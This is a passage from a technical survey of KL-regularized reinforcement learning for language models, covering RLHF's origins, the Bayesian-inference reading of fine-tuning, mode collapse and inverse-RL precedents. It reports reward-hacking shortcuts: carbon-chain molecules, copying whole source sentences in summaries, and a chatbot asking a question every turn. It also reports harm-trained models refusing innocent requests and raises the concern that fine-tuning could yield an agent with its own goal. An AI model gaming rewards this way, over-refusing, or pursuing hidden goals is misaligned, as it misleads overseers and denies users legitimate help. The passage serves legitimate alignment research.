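| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

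The repeated notes disappeared because each one carried a 100-point penalty. At β = 0.5 that is equivalent to 200 nats, far more than any difference in log-probability under the pretrained network. A unique highest note earned only 3 points, which Jaques and colleagues think explains why unique highest notes did not become more common. Their discounting probably mattered more, because it halved the value of future reward at every step. This reward came at the end of the melody, so ten notes earlier it was worth 0.003 points.

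Because of the discount, none of the three versions optimizes the stated objective exactly either, since that objective does not discount reward or divergence later in the sequence.

G-learning did much worse than Ψ-learning, although the two have the same optimum. Jaques and colleagues suggest this is because G-learning mixes in the pretrained probabilities directly, and the pretrained network strongly favors repetition. But the optimal Ψ also contains those probabilities. Initialization may explain the gap instead. If the G network began with the pretrained outputs, its first policy included the pretrained probabilities twice.

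In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred melodies from all three versions to those from the pretrained network. They preferred Q and Ψ to G, with no significant difference between Q and Ψ. So the test provides no evidence that the variety term helped, perhaps because the softmax had already restored most of what Q-learning left out.

The listening test didn't include a network trained on the rules alone, so the evidence for the KL penalty comes from a different measurement. The notes that network chose had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the pretrained network, about the same as picking one of the 38 actions at random. All three penalized versions stayed above that level through three million training steps, so they had kept something of the original songs, but the ratings don't show how much listeners valued it.

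The second test used Ψ-learning to generate molecules, written as strings of characters. The reward favored valid strings and molecules that would be easy to make and useful as drugs.

| Measure | Pretrained | Ψ-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Solubility in fat relative to water (logP) | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Overall drug-likeness, from 0 to 1 | 0.678 | 0.417 |
| Penalty for difficulty of synthesis | −2.77 | −1.79 |

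Drug-likeness fell because the network had learned to generate simple molecules made largely of carbon. In earlier attempts it had generated only "N", or long chains of carbon with unrealistically high solubility scores, and Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for both. The KL term didn't prevent this, even at a β of 2.85. As they point out, carbon is very likely under the pretrained network, so adding more of it increases the divergence only slightly. KL regularization therefore gives weak protection against exploits that are already likely under the reference policy.

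### Learning from a fixed set of conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to chatbots. They put more than 40 dialogue models online for people to talk to and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They then trained new models on this fixed set, without having them talk to people during training.

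The action was the next word, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. The chatbot was rewarded when users expressed positive sentiment, had longer conversations, typed more words or laughed (measured by the number of times they typed "ha"). It was also rewarded for asking questions and for replies close in meaning to the user's message.

Learning from a fixed dataset makes the winner's curse much worse. A model that can explore will try an overrated word, get a poor result and correct its estimate. Without exploration, the error stays and spreads to the values of earlier words. Suppose all 20,000 words are worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 4. At β = 1, the soft value will average at most 0.5, whatever the reference. The soft value gives less protection at lower β, because it approaches the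 highest estimate.

Jaques and colleagues tested KL control against Q-learning without a penalty, a version of that Q-learning with more cautious value estimates, and discrete batch-constrained Q-learning (DBCQ). DBCQ draws several candidate words from the pretrained model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Ninety paid workers talked to the chatbots and rated their quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy from 1 to 7.

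| Method | Quality | Fluency | Total of five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBCQ | 1.64 | 1.87 | 10.58 |
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 11.91 |
| Q-learning, cautious estimates | 1.85 | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| KL control, Q version | 2.38 | 3.24 | 13.98 |
| KL control, Ψ version | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.67 |
| KL control, Ψ version with averaged reference | 2.60 | 3.47 | 14.44 |

The totals have margins of error between 1.5 and 2 points. As a group, the three penalized models scored significantly higher than the others, but the differences among them are too small to interpret. The averaged reference in the last row combines the word probabilities of several pretrained models.

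The unpenalized model learned to ask a question in every turn and to use all 30 words it was allowed, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?". DBCQ did worst even though every word it used came from the pretrained model. Jaques and colleagues explain that its value network had drifted too far to give useful estimates for realistic language. The reference also has to shape the values used to choose among candidates, so restricting the candidates wasn't enough.

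KL control prevented most of the damage that reinforcement learning would otherwise have done to the chatbot, but it did not make the chatbot better than the pretrained model in people's judgment. A footnote reports that the penalized models drew more of the rewarded reactions than the pretrained model but got no better ratings for quality. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, and their other results support that explanation. A model trained on sentiment alone had a total rating of 15.40, higher than any model trained on the full mixture of rewards.

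A model trained on explicit votes reached only 13.00. Users could vote for or against each reply but rarely did, and Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals were the more scalable way to learn preferences. RLHF instead used explicit judgments from paid annotators.

### The penalty moves to preference-trained language models

Ziegler and colleagues cite both Jaques papers as the source of their KL constraint. They kept the frozen pretrained model, which they call ρ, as the reference, but changed most of the rest. The reward came from a model trained on human choices among four responses, and the policy was GPT-2, with 774 million parameters. They also replaced Q-learning and its variants with PPO, so the language model's outputs could represent only probabilities instead of values, and a separate value estimate predicted future reward.

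Just 5,000 explicit human comparisons were enough to train a model that people preferred to the original for 88% of prompts when the goal was cheerful text, and for 86% when it was vivid description. On the cheerful task, people also preferred it to a model trained on an automatic sentiment classifier 77% of the time.

The KL penalty also failed to prevent a shortcut in summarization, where the model was trained with 60,000 comparisons. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked a baseline that copied the first three sentences even more. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The original model already copied occasionally, and its copied sentences were accurate, so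 training reinforced the habit. As with the carbon chains, the shortcut incurred little KL penalty because the reference model already used it.

### The optimum as a yardstick

Before using human judgments, Ziegler and colleagues tested the method on a reward they knew exactly. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log-odds that a text was positive as the true reward, r_s. A smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, continued excerpts from books by 24 tokens. With the classifier choosing in place of human raters, PPO worked nearly as well with a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of those choices as with the true reward.

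Knowing r_s also let them work out how well any policy could do. Their paper gives the optimum as

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^{r_s(x,y)/β}.

The proportionality sign hides Z(x), and their procedure avoids computing it separately. For a given prompt and β, they drew a large number of continuations from ρ, weighted each by e^{r_s/β}, and used the weighted samples to approximate the optimal policy's reward. In symbols, the weighted average is

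Σ_i r_i e^{r_i/β} / Σ_i e^{r_i/β}.

For the earlier thousand draws from the three-response example, this gives 1.350 at β = 1, which is the exact answer. Dividing the denominator by the number of draws gives an estimate of Z.

Repeating this for different values of β traces the highest reward available at each KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues plotted this curve and compared their PPO runs with it. After two million continuations, the amount used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the optimum. More training closed most of the gap, so PPO was approaching the optimal policy, at least on this task.

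They used the weighted samples only for this measurement, although the same samples and weights could have trained a network by weighted regression.

Reweighting samples could also estimate the optimum only over a limited range of divergences. The divergence from reweighting N samples is at most log N, reached when all the weight is on one sample. Representing a policy 10 nats from the reference, the target Ziegler and colleagues later chose for cheerful text, therefore takes at least 22,000 continuations of a single prompt, and a reliable estimate takes many more. At larger divergences, PPO's reward kept rising, but they could no longer draw enough samples to estimate how far it was from the optimum.

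## Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Ziegler and colleagues used the optimal policy only to measure how well PPO was doing. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (May 2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley made it central to their explanation of fine-tuning. They treat the pretrained model as a prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. From this they conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for understanding fine-tuning.

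### From collapse to a posterior

Their argument starts with reward maximization without a penalty. The average reward is highest when all the probability goes to the highest-scoring text, so the optimal model always writes that text, or chooses among several if they tie. Better exploration wouldn't prevent this collapse, because it is the correct solution to the problem. A perfect reward wouldn't help either, because even if people like one text best, they don't want a language model that can write only that text.

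*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (June 2022), by Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, reports a severe example of this. They rewarded a small GPT-2 for any text containing the word "WikiLeaks", with no KL penalty. One text, which mostly repeated "committee chair", appeared 570 times in 10,000 samples.

The theory doesn't fully explain this result. Every text containing the word earned the same reward, so a varied model that always used the word would have been just as optimal as the collapsed one.

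Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede in a footnote that a user who wants a translation may care only about the best one. They reply that a full distribution also conveys the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. Neither reply shows that this user would be worse off with a policy that always gave the translation with the highest true reward.

The next step adds the KL penalty and reads the optimum as a posterior. Let O be the event that a response is "optimal", and suppose that

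P(O | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

A probability can't exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | O) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / P(O), with P(O) = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = Z.

This is the exponentiated-reward policy. In the three-response example at β = 1, subtracting 2 from every reward meets the requirement without changing the optimum.

| Response | Prior | P(O given the response) | Product | Posterior |
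|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | P(O) = 0.378 | 1.000 |

This is also why rejection sampling accepts 38% of draws in this example: it keeps those for which O occurs.

The last step concerns training. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so for any policy π,

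log P(O) ≥ E_π[ r(y) ]/β − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The right side is the KL-regularized objective divided by β. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound. Finding the distribution that maximizes it is called variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. The gap between the two sides is KL(π ‖ π*), as in the original derivation.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley credit the general idea to control as inference, which Levine set out in the 2018 tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Dayan and Hinton, and later Kappen and colleagues, had also treated choosing actions as inference. Most maximum-entropy methods start from a uniform prior over actions, but with language models the prior is a pretrained model that already puts most of its probability on sensible text.

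### What the reward is evidence of

Bayes' rule leaves the meaning of O open. O is easiest to interpret when the reward is the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability that a reader finds a text inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r/β) is that probability, a likelihood in the ordinary sense, and π* is the pretrained model's distribution over texts, given that the reader finds them inoffensive.

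This does not quite hold at other temperatures. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) used the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text is positive as the reward. They justified this choice by imagining a person who picks one text from several, with chances proportional to those probabilities. Given texts rated 0.9 and 0.6, this person picks the first text 60% of the time. But their experiment set β to 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power and makes the odds 58 to 1 in favor of the first text.

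The same reading works for a reward model trained on comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, extended to many options, people choose each response with probability proportional to exp(r). So at β = 1, π* is the distribution of responses they would choose from a very large pool written by the reference model. At β = 0.1, π* reflects a judge with the same ranking but much stronger preferences. If actual raters prefer one response to another 73% of the time, this judge prefers it with odds of 22,000 to 1.

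No such judge exists, and engineers usually choose β for practical reasons. Actual raters also disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite agreement rates of 68% for the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues and 72% for InstructGPT. The formula for the posterior holds regardless, but outside the cases above, "optimality" only names whatever event would make the formula true.

A related difficulty is that, with a KL penalty, maximizing a reward of 0 or 1 is equivalent to conditioning only in the limit as β approaches zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a long study of how to use language models safely as predictors, equates maximizing a reward for camera images that contain a cat with conditioning on a cat being there. Go and colleagues report that "amazing" occurs in about one in 1,000 texts generated by the pretrained model, and "Wikileaks"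 in about eight in a million. With a reward of 1 for using the word and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would use "amazing" 96% of the time but "Wikileaks" only 15% of the time.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. They warn that several conditions may still fit the same reward. For example, training a model to show beautiful scenes might teach it to predict a more beautiful world, or to predict whatever a particular rater likes.

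### Choosing a target and reaching it

The Bayesian reading separates modeling, which is choosing the target distribution, from inference, which is producing samples from it. Reinforcement learning combines the two. The carbon chains reported by Jaques and colleagues were a modeling failure, because the target distribution gave them high probability. PPO's early shortfall in the sentiment experiment of Ziegler and colleagues was an inference failure.

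For the same target, one can train a network to approximate it, or keep the pretrained model fixed and change how it generates text, as rejection sampling does.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley also argue that divergence minimization explains the success of KL-regularized training. They reason that reinforcement learning alone makes language models degenerate, while divergence minimization alone works well. For the second claim they rely on *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2021), which starts from an explicit target distribution.

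If every text must obey a rule, their target is π_ref(y) b(y)/Z, where b(y) is 1 for texts that obey it and 0 for the rest. They can also set requirements for the model's output as a whole, such as that half of its biographies be about women. The target is then

p(y) = π_ref(y) exp( Σ_i λ_i φ_i(y) ) / Z,

where each φ_i measures a feature of the text and the λ_i are adjusted until the averages come out right. Of all distributions that meet the requirements, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model.

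Reward maximization can express requirements of the second kind once the λ_i are known, although Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues say it can't, because a reward scores one text at a time. If 20% of the pretrained model's biographies are about women and the target is 50%, λ is log 4, or 1.39. A reward of 1.39 for each biography of a woman, with β = 1, has exactly the same optimum.

### Two directions, two gradients

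Khalifa and colleagues train the policy by minimizing forward KL, which puts the target first. KL-regularized reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL to its target, with the policy first. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues prove the latter, noting that Ziegler and colleagues had stated the optimum without a derivation. For the same target π*, the gradients are

∇ KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = −E_{y∼π_θ}[ ( π*(y)/π_θ(y) ) ∇ log π_θ(y) ],

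∇ KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = −E_{y∼π_θ}[ log( π*(y)/π_θ(y) ) ∇ log π_θ(y) ].

Both methods sample texts from the current policy, score them and make the better ones more likely. They differ only in the score, which is the ratio of the target probability to the current one in the first method and the logarithm of that ratio in the second.

| Target probability ÷ current probability | Forward KL score, minus its average of 1 | Reverse KL score |
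|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −6.9 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ |

Minimizing forward KL strongly raises the probability of texts that the policy gives too little weight, but barely penalizes texts that are unlikely under the target. This tends to keep the policy's outputs varied, but it makes training noisy because a few rare texts can dominate an update. Reverse KL penalizes texts that are unlikely under the target, so the policy may concentrate on a few safe outputs. If a rule sets the target probability of some texts to zero, reverse KL is infinite for any ordinary language model and can't be used.

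The forward method is weighted regression with a correction for drawing samples from the current policy instead of the reference. Strictly, it isn't reward maximization, since the average of π*/π_θ under π_θ is 1 for every policy, so there is nothing to maximize. Its updates still have the same form as policy-gradient updates. This weakens the claim that divergence minimization succeeds without reinforcement learning, because the method uses most of the same techniques with a different objective.

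In the reverse KL gradient, log Z adds the same constant to every score and drops out on average. The forward gradient contains 1/Z, and these methods estimate Z by sampling:

Z = E_{y∼π_θ}[ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π_θ(y) ].

Z stays fixed as the policy changes, so the estimate can combine samples from all of training. The estimate also becomes more precise as the policy approaches the target. If the two were equal, every sample would give exactly Z. However, samples for one prompt don't help estimate Z for another.

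Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues also subtracted the estimate of Z from the unnormalized score, which centers the score on zero and makes training less noisy. With batches of 256 texts, the model trained this way used "amazing" half the time after a million samples, while the model trained without the subtraction never reached that rate.

### What the experiments compared

The June 2022 paper tested these methods on six separate requirements for the generated text: containing the word "amazing", containing "WikiLeaks", containing a word from a list about science, containing a word from a list about politics, sounding positive, and sounding negative. Every method started from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The table shows the final results averaged over the six tasks. In the last column, higher numbers mean the samples resemble each other more.

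| Method | Requirement met | KL from the pretrained model (nats) | Similarity between samples (Self-BLEU-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 7% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Reward only | 100% | 79.6 | 0.96 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 91% | 5.9 | 0.91 |
| Distributional control | 60% | 3.7 | 0.88 |
| Distributional control, subtracting Z | 60% | 3.2 | 0.88 |

The first comparison is convincing, because the model drifted very far from normal text without a penalty. The comparison between PPO and distributional control is harder to interpret, because the PPO runs adjusted β toward a divergence of 6 nats on every task. A model can use a science word every time at a divergence of only 2.8 nats, so on that task the setting pushed PPO much further than necessary. The two methods also had different targets, and distributional control fell well short of its own, which meets the requirement 100% of the time.

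Go and colleagues ran a cleaner test by fitting the same target with different divergences. On the sentiment task, training with reverse KL gave the most positive text but the least variety. It came closest to the target as measured by reverse KL but did badly on the other measures, while training with forward KL reduced all of them. But on the tasks that required a particular word, training with forward KL did worse than the alternatives even as measured by forward KL, probably because its updates were noisy. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that limits extreme scores, gave the best balance overall.

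These differences persisted in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In theory, they should disappear if the network can represent the target exactly. In a test where it could, the model trained with reverse KL first lost variety and then recovered it. Some of the collapse people see in practice may therefore come from stopping training before it converges.

### Reward and the square root of divergence

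Korbak, Perez and Buckley list several limits of their account. It gives little help with choosing settings such as β, and it doesn't explain why average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

The formula can explain part of this. Suppose that rewards under the reference policy follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The optimal policy at temperature β then raises the average reward by σ²/β, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

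gain in reward = σ √( 2 KL ).

The rule works well even in the three-response example, whose rewards don't follow a bell curve. With σ = 0.78, it predicts gains of 0.63 at β = 1 and 1.06 at β = 0.5. The actual gains are 0.65 and 1.06.

But this relation connects the optimal policies for different temperatures, while Bai and colleagues observed a policy changing during training. The formula would explain their pattern if training passed close to the optimum for one temperature after another, but the Bayesian argument doesn't guarantee that it does.

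### Does the fine-tuned model remain a predictor?

Hubinger and colleagues care about the Bayesian reading because of its implications for safety. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that fine-tuning only conditions a model that predicts text. They see this as the more hopeful possibility and consider it plausible but uncertain. If it is true, engineers can think about which condition they have imposed. If fine-tuning instead produces an agent pursuing its own goal, changing the condition may not change that goal.

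They say that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the result of Korbak, Perez and Buckley held in practice. That seems too strong, because the result concerns the probabilities of outputs, not the process that generates them. An agent that imitated π* on every training prompt would achieve the same objective value as a predictor but could behave differently on other prompts.

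They also point to evidence that trained models don't match the posterior. Fine-tuned models often settle on one successful kind of answer and neglect equally good ones. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse innocent requests. Conditioning on the answer being good shouldn't cause this, because it leaves the relative probabilities of equally good answers unchanged.

### How varied is the posterior?

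Korbak, Perez and Buckley say that the KL penalty preserves the variety of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a formal result. It argues that if the reference gives every action some probability, the optimum does too, so it can't collapse. The optimum does inherit this property, but whether that rules out collapse depends on what counts as collapse. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, A still has some probability, but only about five in a billion.

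In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimum lacks variety at common settings, so even perfect training would lose variety. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at the optimum.

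The other common case is a task with many correct answers that all earn the same reward. The optimal policy gives these answers the same relative probabilities as the reference policy does. If the reference is a pretrained model that writes one correct proof a thousand times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β.

This second case doesn't contradict the Bayesian reading, since a posterior should keep the prior's preferences between hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well. The disagreement is about whether that is what users want. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward response to be likely, so they change the reward. For each response y above a chosen threshold, their method substitutes

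r(z) + β log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) ),

where z is one good response that serves as an anchor. Putting this into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so all the good responses become equally likely. In effect, the method discards the prior among good answers. They report that it improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

They also warn against reversing the order of the policies in the penalty as a shortcut. Doing so changes the target, unlike fitting the original target with forward KL. In the three-response example at β = 1, the optimal probabilities become 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57, and no simple exponential formula describes them.

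*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees with the 2022 argument that maximizing average reward causes collapse, but holds that a KL penalty only counteracts this tendency and needs careful tuning. It instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. Without a KL penalty, the three responses would get probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The penalty can then keep the model close to its pretrained behavior without also having to prevent collapse.

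The symbols in this literature are fairly consistent, although x often stands for the text itself instead of the prompt.

| Source | Reward r | Reference π_ref | Temperature β | Normalizing constant Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Perez and Buckley | r | π₀, sometimes a | β | Z |
| Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues | r | a | β | Z |
| Go and colleagues | r | a | β | Z |
| *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* | V | π₀ | τ | Z |
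| GX-Chen and colleagues | R | π_ref | β | ζ |

### Sampling from the posterior without training the model

Separating modeling from inference has proved useful for models that outsiders can't train. Hwang and colleagues cite the 2022 argument as the basis for Agentic Monte Carlo, which guides several runs of a fixed model toward π*. Earlier methods of this kind for language models needed token probabilities, but Agentic Monte Carlo needs only the model's outputs, so it works with commercial models available only through an interface.

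They compared it with simply taking the best of 15 independent runs.

| Task | Model | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| Science experiments | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| Crafting | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| Crafting | GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

The method lost in the last row. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already so good at crafting that its runs had too little variety for the second network to learn from, and that the method then discarded some promising runs. On the science task, the method took 25 runs to beat GRPO with the same 3-billion-parameter model, and the GRPO scores came from another group's paper.

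These scores are better evidence for guided search than for accurate sampling from π*. Both columns show the highest-reward run out of 15, which isn't a typical sample from the posterior. A method could score well here while getting the posterior's probabilities badly wrong.

### The reward stayed an input

None of these papers solved the formula for the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley say they took the reward model as given and discussed only the next step. Go and colleagues, writing three months before DPO, likewise started from a target and looked for a policy.

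Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues came close to asking the reverse question. They describe the targets of KL-regularized reinforcement learning as restricted in form compared with those of distributional control, and leave the question of which targets it can reach to future work. KL-regularized reinforcement learning can reach any distribution p that gives zero probability to every text with zero probability under the reference π_ref, using the log-ratio reward β log(p(y)/π_ref(y)).

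## Reading rewards off policies before DPO

Economists and roboticists had long inferred rewards from behavior, because they could observe what people did but not what they wanted. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Some of its methods use the same logarithm as DPO, including one posted five days before DPO that learns from human comparisons without a reward model.

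### What a policy reveals about its reward

For a single choice, taking the logarithm of π* and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The two policies and β determine the log-ratio reward but not the term that depends only on the prompt. In the three-response example at β = 1, that term is 1.027, so the log-ratio rewards are each 1.027 below the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

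The inversion works only because of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, a policy that always answers C shows that C has the highest reward, but not by how much. A reward of zero for every answer would also make any policy optimal.

For a sequence of actions, the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s) − V(s′),

where s′ is the next state. With random outcomes, the last term is the average of V(s′), and with discounting it is multiplied by the discount factor γ. Peters and colleagues had printed a relation of this kind for REPS in 2010, with the Bellman error in place of the reward.

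In the example, the optimal policy's log-ratio is 0.011 for starting with "The" and 0.961 for then continuing to C. The soft value is 1.027 at the prompt, 1.039 after "The" and zero at the end. The reward for "The" is therefore 0.011 + 1.027 − 1.039, which is zero up to rounding, and the reward for continuing to C is 0.961 + 1.039 = 2.

An observer who doesn't know the soft values could assign any number to each intermediate state and get a different reward with the same optimal policy. Setting them all to zero would give "The" a reward of 0.011 and the continuation a reward of 0.961. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only V(x) = β log Z(x). Two clips of a robot's movements usually start and end in different states, so comparing them leaves several unknown values.

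### Choice probabilities in economics

Economists ran into this problem when they modeled people who plan ahead. To test one guess about a couple's preferences, they had to work backward from the end of the couple's life to find the best decision at every earlier point, then repeat this for the next guess. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided this by inferring the value of each choice from how often people made it.

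In their model, each option's value includes a random part that the couple knows and the economist doesn't. If the random part follows a particular distribution, called type I extreme value, the choice probabilities are a softmax of the known parts. This is the exponentiated-reward policy with a uniform reference and β = 1. One of their examples is a couple deciding in each period whether to be sterilized or to wait:

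log( p(wait)/p(sterilize) ) = v(wait) − v(sterilize),

where v is the expected value of an option, including its future. If 80% of couples with the same history wait, waiting is worth log 4, or 1.39, more than sterilization. The normalizing constant cancels from the odds. Hotz and Miller also proved that choice probabilities determine the differences in value for other distributions of the random part, so the inversion is more general than the exponential formula.

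To value the future, they needed the average value of the best option, including its random part. With the extreme-value distribution, this average equals v(j) − log p(j) plus a known constant, for any option j. This is the soft value, computed from one option's value and its probability instead of a sum over all options. Since sterilization ends the sequence of decisions, they needed choice probabilities only one period ahead.

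They applied the method to white married couples in the 1975 National Fertility Survey, who could choose sterilization, temporary contraception or no contraception. They estimated the probabilities from observed frequencies, smoothing across similar histories where data were sparse.

This is a precedent for the algebra, but Hotz and Miller used the choice probabilities to avoid computing values and still fitted a separate formula for the benefits and costs of children. Their method also needs data on every history that can occur, which would be impossible to collect for text.

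### Taxi routes and an exact normalizing constant

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred the preferences of taxi drivers from their routes. They assumed that

P(path) = exp( reward(path) ) / Z,

which is again π* with a uniform reference and β = 1. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They chose the weights that made the recorded routes most probable. At each step of the fitting, a weight rises if its feature is more common in the recorded routes than in the routes the model predicts.

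This requires Z, which an algorithm computes by working backward from the destination, summing the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish from each road segment. As in Todorov's mazes, the sum is manageable because many routes share segments. When actions have random outcomes, the method must also approximate Z as the same for every possible set of outcomes.

Ziebart and colleagues show why the soft value matters with an example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one-third. Earlier models chose each turn according to the single best route after it, so they gave the separate route one-half and the other two a quarter each. The soft value corrects this by valuing the shared road log 2 higher than the separate route, because the shared road leads to two good routes.

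The data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The team trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn choice, using its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
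| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over the best alternative was small but statistically significant. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed set of reasonably good routes when fitting the weights, so even here Z did not cover every possible path.

They fitted a reward by repeatedly solving for the behavior it would produce. They did not write the reward in terms of a policy, and did not need to because they had a road map.

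### A policy inside a classifier

For a robot with continuous movements, no algorithm can add up every path. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), by Finn and colleagues, addresses this problem with a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning that uses samples. A generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce realistic samples and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The paper shows that the two methods are mathematically equivalent if the discriminator also receives the probability that the generator assigns to each sample.

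In the notation used here, the discriminator estimates the probability that a person, and not the policy, produced a trajectory τ as

σ( r(τ) − log Z − log π(τ) ),

where π(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities and Z is one more number to learn. When the discriminator can do no better than chance, log π(τ) equals r(τ) − log Z, which is the logarithm of the optimal policy.

This puts a policy's log-probability inside a logistic function seven years before DPO. The function predicts who produced a behavior, while DPO's predicts which of two responses a person prefers. The reward is also a separate model, and the policy still has to learn from it by reinforcement learning.

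Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used single steps instead of whole trajectories. In their discriminator, f(s,a,s′) − log π(a|s) takes the place of the expression in parentheses, with

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

This has the form of the multi-step inversion. If f matches the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, g can represent the reward and h the soft value.

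Separating the two matters if the environment changes. Suppose a robot learns to reach a door, and the learned reward includes credit for moving toward it. If someone then builds a wall across the direct route, that credit can lead the robot into the wall, while a reward for reaching the door still makes sense. Fu and colleagues report that their rewards remained useful after the environment's dynamics changed, and that their method greatly outperformed earlier ones in such tests.

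### Training a policy to satisfy the identity

Nachum and colleagues turned the multi-step relation into a training loss in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method, path consistency learning, trains a policy and a state value together. For d consecutive steps, starting from state s₀, it minimizes the square of

Σ_t γ^t [ r_t − β log π(a_t|s_t) ] + γ^d V(s_d) − V(s₀),

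where t runs from 0 to d − 1. This quantity is zero on every path when π and V are optimal, so the method can learn from old data as well as from the current policy's actions. The state value V replaces the normalizing constant, and a network learns it from data.

This version rewards entropy, which amounts to a uniform reference. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a successor, Trust-PCL, which also penalizes divergence from an earlier policy and so introduces the log-ratio. Applied to a prompt and a complete response, with only the KL penalty, this kind of loss becomes

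( r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − V(x) )².

In the three-response example at β = 1, the loss is zero for all three responses only if the policy is π* and V is 1.027. If V were fixed at zero, the probabilities would have to sum to 2.79, so no policy could bring all three losses to zero. Training on individual scored responses can therefore recover both the optimal policy and log Z without summing over all responses.

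However, the loss requires observed rewards. Nachum and colleagues tested their original method on algorithmic tasks, and the Trust-PCL experiments used continuous control, where a simulator supplied the rewards. Applying the loss to language models would have removed PPO from RLHF but kept the reward model.

### Replacing the reward with a Q-function

Many inverse reinforcement learning methods alternate between adjusting a reward and running reinforcement learning on it. Garg and colleagues combined these loops in *IQ-Learn* (2021) by replacing the reward with a soft Q-function. Since an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of what follows,

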